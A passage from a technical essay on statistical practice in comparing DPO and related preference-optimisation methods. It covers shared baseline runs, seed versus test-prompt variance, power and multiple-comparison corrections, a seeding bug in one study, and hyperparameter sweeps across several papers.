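$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right).$$

With twelve settings, the variance is $1.08\sigma^2$ for one baseline run and $0.33\sigma^2$ for four. Three extra baseline runs therefore remove more than two thirds of the variance, while keeping one baseline run and doubling the settings to 24 would remove only 4%.

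An appendix to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* illustrates how comparisons can move together. When the researchers retrained DPO and three earlier versions of the method with a second seed, all three reward advantages over DPO rose, from 0.26–0.41 to 0.83–0.86. A weaker second DPO run would raise all three, but the new method's runs also changed, and the win rates barely moved.

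The shared run doesn't matter to someone who only wants to beat a DPO model they already have, because that model's score is fixed. Sharing the run becomes a problem when authors treat the count of winning settings as evidence about DPO in general, which is how most readers will understand a claim that a new method beats DPO.

### What the margins add to the count

When all 24 comparisons share a baseline, one unlucky baseline run could explain 24 wins, but only if the wins are small. The PLC-DPO wins average 9.3 points above 50%, and a count of wins doesn't include that margin.

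One way to use it is to test whether the DPO run could plausibly come from the same distribution as the new method's runs. The 24 win rates have a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If DPO's win rate varied as much from run to run, the gap between one DPO run and the mean of the 24 would have a standard error of $2.9\sqrt{1+1/24}\approx 2.9$ points. The observed gap is 3.1 times this standard error, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.005 in a t-test.

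The twelve UNM-DPO reward differences have a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.50. The same calculation gives a ratio of only 1.2 and a p-value of about 0.25. A shared baseline run that scored low by ordinary chance could explain this result, but it is much less likely to explain the PLC-DPO result.

The limited number of test prompts weakens both results a little. The three benchmarks in the PLC-DPO sweep have 2,000, 805 and 80 prompts but count equally in the average, so the smallest, Vicuna, contributes most of the uncertainty. Together they add a standard error of up to 2.0 points, shared by all 24 comparisons, which lowers the ratio from 3.1 to about 2.6. For UNM-DPO, the ratio falls from 1.2 to about 0.9.

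The calculation also depends on an assumption about DPO that can't be checked from either sweep, because a single run doesn't show how much scores vary between runs. The spread among the 24 PLC-DPO scores includes real effects of the hyperparameters, so it probably overstates that method's random variation, but DPO's variation could still be larger.

Other results in the two papers help us judge whether their DPO runs were unlucky. In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues trained DPO with three seeds and compared the resulting models with a DPO run that used seed 42. Their average win rates against that run were between 41% and 48% on the three benchmarks, so the seed-42 run was better than a typical one. If the sweep also used it as the reference, PLC-DPO was compared with a stronger baseline than an average DPO run.

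*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* also compares eight existing methods with the same DPO run on the same 224 prompts, and six of them earned a higher average reward than DPO. The median difference from DPO across all eight was +0.79, almost the same as the +0.80 median of the twelve UNM-DPO configurations. Most of these methods may be better than DPO on this dataset, but a weak DPO run would produce the same pattern. In either case, the eleven wins are not evidence of an advantage specific to UNM-DPO.

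Two PLC-DPO scores also differ without explanation. The default configuration scored 58.3% in the sweep. In the main results, the default recipe's win rates on the same three benchmarks, with the same base model, average 65.7%, higher than any setting in the sweep. If both scores describe the same recipe, something other than the six hyperparameters, perhaps a new training run or a different DPO reference, changed the result by more than seven points. This doesn't undermine the conclusion that PLC-DPO beat its reference, but it makes the differences between its settings hard to interpret.

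PLC-DPO is identical to DPO when the maximum correction strength is zero, but the lowest value Cho and colleagues tried was 0.25, which gave a win rate of 55.0%. A few runs at zero, with the same code and scoring, would have shown how much a retrained DPO model's win rate can differ from 50%.

### Separate baseline runs and shares that shrink towards 50%

Training a new baseline run for every setting removes the shared error. It also makes the count much less favourable to a method with a small but consistent advantage.

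Suppose that the new method's true score is higher than DPO's by the same amount, $\delta$, at every setting. The true share of winning settings is then 100%. Researchers train both methods with $s$ seeds at each setting and compare the averages. Each average has a variance of $\sigma^2/s$, so the observed difference has a mean of $\delta$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/s}$. If the random variation follows a normal distribution, the probability of observing a win at any one setting is

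$$P(\text{win})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{s}}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. This is also the share of wins to expect across the whole sweep:

| True gain at every setting | 1 seed | 3 seeds | 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta=\sigma/2$ | 64% | 73% | 79% |
| $\delta=\sigma$ | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| $\delta=2\sigma$ | 92% | 99% | over 99% |

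If one method were better than another by half a standard deviation across seeds at every setting, it would be expected to win only 64% of the settings with one seed per method. Researchers would need 22 seeds per method at each setting to expect it to win 95%. Adding settings wouldn't raise the expected share, only make the estimate of 64% more precise.

The same thing happens when the new method loses at some settings. If it is better by $\sigma/2$ at 80% of settings and worse by $\sigma/2$ at the rest, the expected share of settings it wins with one seed is $0.8\times 64\%+0.2\times 36\%\approx 58\%$. Random variation moves every setting's expected contribution towards 50%, and the shift is largest where the true difference is small. The strength of this effect in practice depends on $\sigma$, which researchers have measured in repeated-run experiments.

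A 64% share from single runs could therefore come from a method that is slightly better everywhere, or from one that is much better at about two thirds of settings and much worse at the rest. A user might adopt the first method without tuning it but would need to be careful with the second. A reader can often tell the two apart from the list of differences, which would cluster around a small positive value in the first case and form two separate groups in the second.

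The average difference does not shrink in this way, because its expected value is $\delta$ for any number of seeds. It also makes better use of the same runs. With 24 settings, one run of each method at each setting and a true gain of $\sigma/2$, a two-sided sign test at the 5% level requires at least 18 wins and would detect the gain only 18% of the time. A t-test on the 24 differences would detect it about 38% of the time. Neither test is reliable at this sample size, but readers of a paper that publishes only the count can run only the weaker one.

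A shared baseline run would leave the expected share in this example at 64%, but the share would vary widely between sweeps. The expected share would be 93% if the only DPO run landed one standard deviation below its true average, and 31% if it landed one standard deviation above. Two teams could repeat the same sweep with different DPO seeds and reach opposite conclusions about which method usually wins.

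### A fixed grid or a sample of settings

The right measure of uncertainty also depends on which settings the claim covers. If it covers only the settings in the grid, the choice of settings adds no sampling error. The true share is then the proportion of those settings at which the new method's average score over unlimited seeds would be higher. With enough seeds and test prompts, the researchers could determine this share exactly, and a true share of 11 in 12 would be reported as 92% with no interval around it. The Wilson interval instead treats the twelve settings as a random sample and gives a range for the share in a larger population of settings.

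If researchers draw their settings at random from a wider space, as Cooper and colleagues did in their defence against misleading searches, the choice of settings also becomes a source of error. If the true share of wins in the whole space is 80%, the share in a random sample of 24 settings has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, even with enough seeds per model to make each win or loss certain. The Wilson interval is appropriate for this sampling error, provided that the comparisons do not share a noisy baseline run. With few seeds, however, it is an interval for the shrunken share rather than the true one.

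Enough compute for 24 runs of each method could cover 24 settings with one seed each or six settings with four seeds each. For a claim about a fixed grid of six settings, the second plan is better because it reduces the noise from seeds, which is the only source of uncertainty. For a claim about a wide space of settings, covering more of them is usually worth the extra noise in each comparison. If a method truly wins in 80% of the space, an estimate from six random settings would have a standard error of about 16 points.

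Neither sweep used randomly chosen settings. The UNM-DPO grid includes every combination of its values, so a claim about those twelve configurations needs no extrapolation. PLC-DPO's sweep covers 24 of the $4^6=4{,}096$ combinations possible with four values for each of six hyperparameters. Because Cho and colleagues changed one hyperparameter at a time, any two of their settings share at least four of the six values. The sweep can reveal the effect of a single bad choice, but not of two that are harmful only together. No interval calculated from the 24 results can correct for this, because the untested combinations had no chance of being selected.

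## Variation from training seeds and test prompts

A win at one setting can come from a better method, a lucky seed or a favourable set of test prompts. Researchers can estimate the effect of the prompts from a single trained model. They have to train again at the same setting with a different seed to measure the effect of the seed, which takes a lot of compute. One 2026 study did this for DPO and 19 other methods, but a software fault makes its results hard to interpret.

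### Standard errors from test prompts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a benchmark as a random sample from an unlimited population of similar prompts. If $s_i$ is a model's score on prompt $i$ and $\bar s$ is its average over $n$ prompts, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)^2}.$$

When each prompt is scored as a win (1) or a loss (0), this is almost exactly $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$. A 15% win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts therefore has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. For tests with fewer than a few hundred prompts, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns against the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side, and the Wilson interval is safer.

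The standard error of the difference between two models that answered the same prompts is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\,r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their scores across prompts. Setting $r=0$ gives the unpaired formula, which suits models tested on different prompts. On shared prompts, $r$ is usually positive because models tend to find the same prompts hard. If both models have the same standard error and $r=0.5$, pairing halves the variance. (A worked example in Miller gives a reduction of one third for this correlation, but the formula gives one half.)

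Pairing helps less when models sample their answers, because a model may succeed on a prompt once and fail the next time, and this variation is unrelated between models. Researchers can reduce it by averaging the scores of several answers per prompt. In an example where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, Miller calculates that two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Sampling more answers could cut it by at most two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts.

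Related prompts also provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. On MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the standard error was 1.9 times as large once Miller accounted for the grouping of translations by question.

### Prompt variation in the RDPO sweep

The sweep in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* shows how much these standard errors matter to a count of wins. RDPO scored above the SFT model's 15.11% at four of its five settings. The intervals below treat the two win rates in each comparison as independent:

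| β₁ | RDPO win rate | Difference from SFT model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.68% | −3.43 | −6.8 to −0.1 |
| 1/10 | 23.38% | +8.27 | +4.4 to +12.1 |
| 1/40 | 17.83% | +2.72 | −0.9 to +6.3 |
| 1/100 | 16.04% | +0.93 | −2.6 to +4.5 |
| 1/125 | 15.17% | +0.06 | −3.4 to +3.6 |

Only the best setting is clearly better than the SFT model. The evidence for the loss to the SFT model at β₁ = 1 is stronger than the evidence for three of the four wins. ML-RDPO also has four wins, but three of them have intervals that exclude zero.

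Comparing the models prompt by prompt could make these results more precise. At β₁ = 1/40, RDPO won on about 22 more prompts than the SFT model. If their wins were unrelated, one model would win and the other lose on about 222 of the 805 prompts. The paired interval would exclude zero if their results differed on fewer than about 125 prompts, which means a correlation above about 0.44. No plausible correlation would make the interval exclude zero for the gain of 0.06 points.

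These win rates were probably measured against GPT-4, which the paper uses as the opponent in some of its other comparisons. The table gives the opponent as the reference model, but that can't be right if the reference is the SFT model, which would score about 50% against itself. The choice of opponent affects what a win rate of 23% means but not the comparison between rows.

Most error bars in this paper show variation across prompts, but those in the opening summary show the standard deviation across three base models. Neither kind measures how much the results of a second training run at the same setting would differ.

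### Twenty methods with five seeds each

Li (2026) set out to measure this in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with DPO and 19 alternatives. Each method had five seeds, for 100 runs in total. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the GSM8K training problems. All methods shared the same data, optimiser and learning rate of 1e-6. The score was exact-match accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The models always chose the most likely next token, so sampling added no variation to their answers.

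Li compared each alternative with DPO using Welch's t-test. For $k$ seeds per method, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar A-\bar B}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_A^2/k+\hat\sigma_B^2/k}},$$

where $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are the average scores and $\hat\sigma_A$ and $\hat\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations across seeds. The result is compared with a t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal because a few runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Unlike the ordinary t-test, Welch's version doesn't assume that both methods vary equally. This matters here, since the reported standard deviations range from 0.60 points for ORPO to 5.13 for AlphaPO.

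If no method differed from DPO and the 19 tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at a threshold of 0.05 would be 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/19, or 0.0026. The tests are not independent, because all 19 use the same five DPO runs, but the correction still keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%.

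DPO averaged 49.76%. Eleven alternatives had higher averages and eight had lower ones. The table shows five of them, with intervals calculated from the reported means and standard deviations and not corrected for multiple comparisons:

| Method | Difference from DPO | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | +4.12 | +1.3 to +6.9 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | +3.85 | +0.8 to +6.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | +2.59 | −0.2 to +5.4 | 0.061 |
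| KTO | +0.71 | −2.5 to +3.9 | 0.62 |
| SimPO | −11.54 | −14.7 to −8.3 | below 0.0001 |

Only SimPO's difference from DPO passed the corrected threshold, and SimPO was worse. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false positives among the reported findings, gives the same result. Li concludes that changes to the loss function bring negligible gains, puts their effect at about one point, and advises practitioners to use standard DPO.

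The same correction applies to a sweep of settings. The two sweeps in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* compare ten settings with the SFT model, so the corrected threshold is 0.005. Of the eight wins, only the best one for each variant is significant at that threshold.

### What five seeds can detect

Failing to find a significant improvement is informative only if the test would probably have detected a real one. Li overstates the sensitivity of five seeds, claiming 80% power to detect a difference of 1.0 point or 0.8 standard deviations. With five seeds per method and normally distributed scores, a test at the 5% level has 80% power only for a difference of about 2.0 standard deviations, or about 3.4 at the Bonferroni threshold. If both methods vary as much as DPO did, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points, these differences are 4.6 and 7.7 points.

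For a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, the power is only 20%, or about 2% after the correction. The number of seeds needed per method is roughly

$$k\approx 2\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}}}{d}\right)^2,$$

where $d$ is the true difference in standard deviations. The two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% test with 80% power. With a small adjustment for using a t-test, detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations takes 26 seeds per method, or about 49 at the corrected threshold. Detecting a gain of one point with DPO's reported standard deviation would take about 80 seeds per method even without the correction.

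The uncorrected interval for ORPO's gain over DPO runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points, but an interval that matches the Bonferroni threshold runs from about −2 to +10. ORPO also had the highest average of the 19 alternatives, so its observed gain is probably larger than the true one. The data do not establish that ORPO is better than DPO, nor do they show that its advantage is negligible.

To support a claim that the gains are no larger than about one point, the intervals would have to lie below or close to that value. That is impossible with these data for any method whose average is near DPO's. The DPO average alone has a standard error of 1.0 point, so even a method measured without error would have an interval extending nearly three points on each side. The data support only the narrower conclusion that the study found no method reliably better than DPO at these settings and could easily have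 missed gains of several points.

### SimPO at an unusual setting

SimPO's loss of 11.5 points is too large to attribute to low statistical power, but it applies to only one setting. Li says that the 20 methods used their published default hyperparameters. However, the configuration lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, while SimPO's developers searched β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.3 and 1.6. A β of 0.1 is common for DPO, whose β is on a different scale.

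The effect is clearest in the ratio γ/β, the gap in average log-probability per token at which $\sigma$ reaches one half. The ratio is 5 in this study and at most 0.8 in the developers' search. At a gap of 0.8, the typical token of the preferred response is about 2.2 times as probable as that of the other response. At a gap of 5, it is about 148 times as probable, which is hardly achievable for two fluent answers to the same problem. Almost no pair can come close to a gap of 5, so training pushes nearly every pair apart with similar force instead of concentrating on those the model still ranks wrongly.

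These values of β and γ may explain the low score, but the study doesn't test whether they do. The same values produced the best result among the larger models, so they are not harmful everywhere. A few runs with β = 2.0 and γ = 1.0 would show whether the low score comes from SimPO itself or from this configuration. Running five seeds can't show this, because they all use the same β and γ.

### Seeds that left the training unchanged

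Li discovered after the experiments that changing the seed had often had no effect. Three DPO runs with different seeds, for example, all scored exactly 51.18%. PyTorch, the software library used for training, has a component called DistributedSampler that shuffles the training data and divides it among processors. This component has its own seed, which is 0 by default, and the training code never passed it the run's seed, so every run saw the data in the same order. Full fine-tuning starts from existing parameters, so the runs did not differ in random initialisation either.

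It is unclear how much this affected the 100 runs in the main comparison. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final loss was identical to the last digit across all five seeds. Yet every method has a standard deviation of at least 0.60 points in the results table. Identical models that always choose the most likely token should get nearly identical scores. The variation may have come from the scoring, or the models may have differed even though their final losses matched. If all five runs of a method produced the same model, the study has only one training run of that method, and the p-value does not measure how much the result would change with another seed.

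After repairing the code, Li retrained four preference-optimisation methods and SFT with three seeds each:

| Method | Before repair | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Mean of repaired runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 | 54.36 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 | 52.24 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 51.15 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 49.08 |
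| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 | 38.67 |

The order of the methods stayed the same, but the old SimPO score was 4.8 points above the new average and higher than all three new runs. All five old scores were above the new averages, perhaps because the old data order suited every method or because the repair changed something else.

These 15 runs are better evidence about seeds than the larger comparison, and they fit poorly with the conclusion that the loss function makes a difference of only about one point. IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, beat DPO by an average of 3.2 points, and its worst run was better than DPO's best. The 95% interval for the difference is about 1.5 to 4.8 points, with a p-value of about 0.01 before any correction. The larger comparison may therefore have hidden a gain of several points, although three seeds, one setting and one benchmark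 are not enough to prove that IPO is better in general.

DPO's standard deviation was 0.75 points across the three repaired runs, compared with 2.27 in the main comparison. (Li reports 0.61 for the repaired runs because the calculation divides by n, the number of runs, rather than n − 1.) The samples are too small to show whether 0.75 or 2.27 is closer to the true value. If scores are normally distributed, the three repaired runs give a 95% interval for the standard deviation of about 0.4 to 4.7 points.

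### The reversal at 7 billion parameters

Li also reports that the ranking reverses in a larger model. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8%, DPO 83.9%, IPO 81.4%, KTO 80.2% and SFT 76.4%. Nine of the ten pairs of methods changed order compared with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, all except the pair IPO and KTO.

The study did not repeat its 7B runs after the repair. It lists two seeds per method at this size, but the reported standard deviations for SFT, DPO and SimPO are 0.0, so there is effectively only one training run of each. If seed variation at 7B were similar to that in the repaired 1.5B runs, the difference between one SimPO run and one run of DPO or SFT would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. SimPO's lead over DPO is 2.0 points, which is less than one standard error. Its lead over SFT is 9.4 points, or about four standard errors, so ordinary seed variation is unlikely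 to explain it.

The reversal also depends on how the software extracts answers. The scores above use strict matching, which accepts an answer only in the expected format. With a more flexible rule, DPO leads with 85.0%, followed by IPO with 83.1%, KTO with 82.5%, SimPO with 81.0% and SFT with 80.3%. SimPO falls from first place to fourth, and its lead over SFT shrinks to 0.7 points. Much of the apparent reversal may therefore come from how the models format their answers rather than from their mathematics. Li considers this effect a partial explanation.

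The two sizes were also trained differently. The 7B models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, while the 1.5B models were trained in full. LoRA and full training gave similar results in a check at 3 billion parameters, but almost all of those comparisons used single runs. DPO, the only method with two seeds in that check, scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

The evidence for a second claimed reversal is even weaker. On MATH, a harder benchmark with 5,000 problems, five of the 1.5B models scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. Sampling of the problems gives each score a standard error of about 0.6 points. The models' order could easily change with another set of problems, so it is poor evidence that the ranking on MATH differs from the one on GSM8K.

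### Seed variation beside prompt variation

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) compared the two sources of variation directly in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, although they studied supervised fine-tuning rather than preference optimisation. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between training datasets. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, and the three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions.

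The standard deviation of these scores across seeds is 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, less than half the standard deviation across seeds. They estimate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per configuration, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

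They also caution that, with only three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two runs scored almost the same and the third scored far worse, which doesn't look like ordinary symmetric variation. The third run gave no answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. If occasional failures cause most of the variation, power calculations based on a normal distribution are only a rough guide, and a comparison with one seed per method may depend on which method happened to fail. Other measures were much more stable. For example, the median length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

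Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, repeated DPO training with different seeds, but they measured changes inside the model rather than benchmark scores. They recorded which internal features of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model tended to be active together and kept the 10,000 strongest links. After 29 training steps, four DPO models differed from the starting model in 3.2% to 3.6% of the links and from one another in 3.0% to 3.3%. By this measure, changing the seed made almost as much difference as the training itself. For SFT, the change from the starting model was clearly larger than the differences between seeds. Benchmark scores may not follow the same pattern.

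Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on what a few runs can establish without assumptions about the shape of the variation. If $k_1$ runs of one method and $k_2$ runs of another are exchangeable, the probability that their results fall into two ranges that do not overlap is at most

$$\frac{2\,k_1!\,k_2!}{(k_1+k_2)!}.$$

Their proof concerns distances from a starting model, but the same counting argument applies to benchmark scores. With five runs of each method, a test that uses only the ranking of the runs cannot give a p-value below 1/126, or 0.8%. Such a test would need at least six seeds per method to meet Li's corrected threshold of 0.26%, however large the difference. The very small p-value for SimPO depends on the t-test's assumption that scores are normally distributed, but a gap of about five standard deviations leaves little doubt about the result at that setting, provided that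 the runs were really different.

In *The Illusion of Diversity*, a reinforcement-learning study, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report variation from test prompts and from training seeds separately. To test whether their method finds more varied solutions than a baseline, they resampled 441 problems to get an interval for the average gain in distinct strategies. To compare accuracy, they trained both methods with the same three seeds. The accuracy gains over the baseline were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points for a 1.5B model and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points for a 7B model.

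These gains are consistent across the three seeds. A t-interval for the 1.5B model runs from 1.8 to 2.6 points, well above zero, but a sign test with three seeds can't give a two-sided p-value below 25%. Fu and colleagues say that the runs support repeatability, and they avoid strong claims of statistical significance. This is reasonable because the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

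### Choosing between more prompts and more seeds

Researchers with a fixed budget need to know which source of variation is larger. If each method has $k$ seeds and all models answer the same $n$ prompts, the variance of the average difference is approximately

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{\tau^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a score across seeds and $\tau$ is the standard deviation, across prompts, of the difference between the two methods. The table applies this to two methods that each score about 50% on GSM8K, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results on the same problem. The two values of $\sigma$ are the 2.27 points that Li reports for DPO in the main comparison and the 0.75 points calculated above from the three repaired runs.

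| Design | Standard error if σ = 2.27 | Standard error if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| One seed per method, 1,319 problems | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| One seed per method, four times as many problems | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Five seeds per method, 1,319 problems | 2.0 | 1.5 |

With the larger seed variation, quadrupling the test set barely helps, while using five seeds cuts the standard error by more than 40%. With the smaller seed variation, the larger test set helps more and also takes less compute. The calculation slightly understates the benefit of adding test problems, because part of the difference between seeds comes from individual answers flipping by chance, and these flips average out over a longer test. Running the baseline a few times before the main experiment gives a rough first estimate of $\sigma$.

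Testing on more prompts gives more precise scores for the trained models. It can show that one model is better than another on this kind of prompt, which is enough to choose which of the two to deploy. Sampling more answers per prompt also makes the scores more precise, but only by reducing the randomness in the answers. Neither can show that the better model's training method would win again after retraining, and neither corrects a judge's systematic errors.

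More seeds can show whether a method's advantage persists when the model is retrained at a given setting, as long as researchers check that changing the seed changes the training. Comparing the final losses or the model files of two runs takes little time and would have revealed the fault in DistributedSampler. But even 100 seeds for SimPO at β = 0.1 would only measure performance at that setting more precisely. Researchers have to train SimPO at β = 2.0 to find out whether it does better at that value.

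## Experiments that train many settings of one or more methods

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried eleven values of β when they used SimPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics. The best was 20, which is 200 times the value Li used with a smaller model from the same family. At β = 20, SimPO trailed DPO by 4.0 points on GSM8K, whereas it trailed by 11.5 points in Li's main comparison. The two studies also used different models and training data, so β may not explain the whole change.

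Four studies trained models at many settings, each for a different reason. Ahrabian and colleagues looked for the method that best suits people who can't tune much. Gorbatovski and colleagues asked which features of a loss still matter after tuning. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms, including several from classical reinforcement learning. Mahadik and Golebiowski studied only DPO and varied the model and the dataset.

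| Study | Methods | Models | Settings per method | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrabian and colleagues | DPO, length-normalised DPO, SimPO | Phi-3 Medium | 5, 6 and 24 combinations of β and γ, each at several learning rates and two training lengths | Reward model |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Eight | Llama 3B and 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | 7 to 36 on Llama 8B | Win rates, mathematics accuracy |
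| Spangher and colleagues | 17 | Gemma 2B | 27 per task in the stated grid | Reward, text overlap, win rate |
| Mahadik and Golebiowski | DPO | Qwen3 from 0.6B to 14B, three Llama models | 9 to 18 | Eleven benchmarks |

### Similar peaks but different spreads

Ahrabian and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on preference pairs from the SafeRLHF dataset and tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF. Both datasets concern helpful and safe answers, but their examples come from different sources. This imitates the situation of a developer who can't know exactly what users will ask. A small reward model scored the answers. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

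Their length-normalised version of DPO, LN-DPO, divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. This is equivalent to SimPO with a separate margin for each pair:

$$\gamma_{\text{pair}}=\beta\,[a_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-a_{\text{ref}}(y_l)]$$

Here $a_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the average log-probability per token under the reference model. LN-DPO requires a larger gap for pairs where the SFT model already favours the preferred response, whereas SimPO requires the same gap for every pair.

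At their best settings, the three methods had nearly equal average rewards. SimPO's was 2.7% higher than DPO's, and LN-DPO's was 0.3% higher than DPO's. When the reward model compared the best SimPO and DPO runs prompt by prompt, SimPO won 51.1% of the time, DPO won 47.5% and the rest were ties. The difference in length was clearer, with SimPO's answers 23% shorter. SimPO was run with 24 combinations of β and γ and DPO with five values of β, so SimPO had almost five times as many chances to produce a high score. Its small lead in reward is therefore weak evidence that its best achievable reward is higher.

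The gap was wider than at the peak when Ahrabian and colleagues compared each method's run at the 75th percentile, the one that scored higher than three quarters of that method's runs. DPO's win rate against SimPO fell to 44.3%. If ties were as rare as at the peak, SimPO's lead grew from 3.6 points to about 10. Someone who tries two or three random settings and keeps the best can typically expect a result near the 75th percentile (the next section explains this calculation), so this comparison is more relevant than the peak to a user with a small tuning budget. It still involves only one run per method, and another seed could change either score.

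LN-DPO and SimPO scored higher on average across the grid, while many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model. The share of random pairs of runs that a method wins counts wins over these failed runs the same as wins over good ones. Plotting the methods' full score distributions alongside the SFT model's score lets readers judge how much of the advantage comes from such failures.

The distributions also depend on the ranges of β tested. DPO's β varied by a factor of 50, from 0.01 to 0.5, but SimPO's varied by a factor of only 2.5, from 1.0 to 2.5. DPO generally did better at lower values, so the settings with β = 0.3 and β = 0.5, which make up 40% of its grid, probably pulled its distribution down. DPO may therefore look more fragile partly because its range was wider.

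Gorbatovski and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about stability from Ahrabian and colleagues. They plotted scores against the ratio of the learning rate to β and found that methods with a reference model, such as DPO, were generally less prone to deterioration than methods without one, such as SimPO. In their Llama experiments, β varied by a factor of 100 for both DPO and SimPO. Their highest learning rate was 1e-6, whereas Ahrabian and colleagues tried rates up to 2e-5. The models and data also differed, so it is unclear which of these differences caused the disagreement. Neither DPO nor SimPO therefore has an established advantage in robustness across all reasonable hyperparameter ranges.

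### Differences between methods after tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues sorted eight methods by how their losses use a pair. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the scores that a method gives to the preferred and dispreferred responses, such as DPO's log-ratios. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between them, while a pointwise loss has a separate term for each:

$$\ell_{\text{pairwise}}=\phi(r_w-r_l),\qquad \ell_{\text{pointwise}}=\psi_+(r_w)+\psi_-(r_l)$$

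DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods. The pointwise methods are APO-Zero, NCA, ASFT and Cal-DPO, although Cal-DPO's loss also contains a pairwise term.

ORPO and ASFT originally had no β and combined supervised fine-tuning with preference optimisation in a single loss. For a fairer comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the fine-tuning into a separate stage and multiplied each score by β. ORPO's loss became

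$$\ell_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[o(y_w)-o(y_l)]\bigr),\qquad o(y)=\log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is the response's probability adjusted for length. Setting β = 1 restores ORPO's original preference term.

On Reddit summaries, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. ASFT's best win rate was 87.2%, 4 points below DPO's 91.2%. A researcher who compared tuned DPO with ASFT at β = 1 could therefore have reported a gap of more than 40 points, almost all of it due to tuning.

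In the instruction-following experiments, Llama models were fine-tuned on the UltraChat dataset and then trained with preference optimisation on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column gives the average over each method's three best settings.

| Method | Type | Best, 3B | Best, 8B | Top three, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
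| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

The best pairwise runs at 8B are within 1.5 points of one another, but the two groups of methods are clearly separate. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this separation using all 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four. At 8B, the pairwise methods took the top four places on all four measures: the two AlpacaEval 2 win rates, the Arena-Hard score and the MT-Bench score. Only one of the 70 divisions gives a difference this large in their favour, so the one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can produce. At 3B, the p-values ranged from 0.014 to 0.443.

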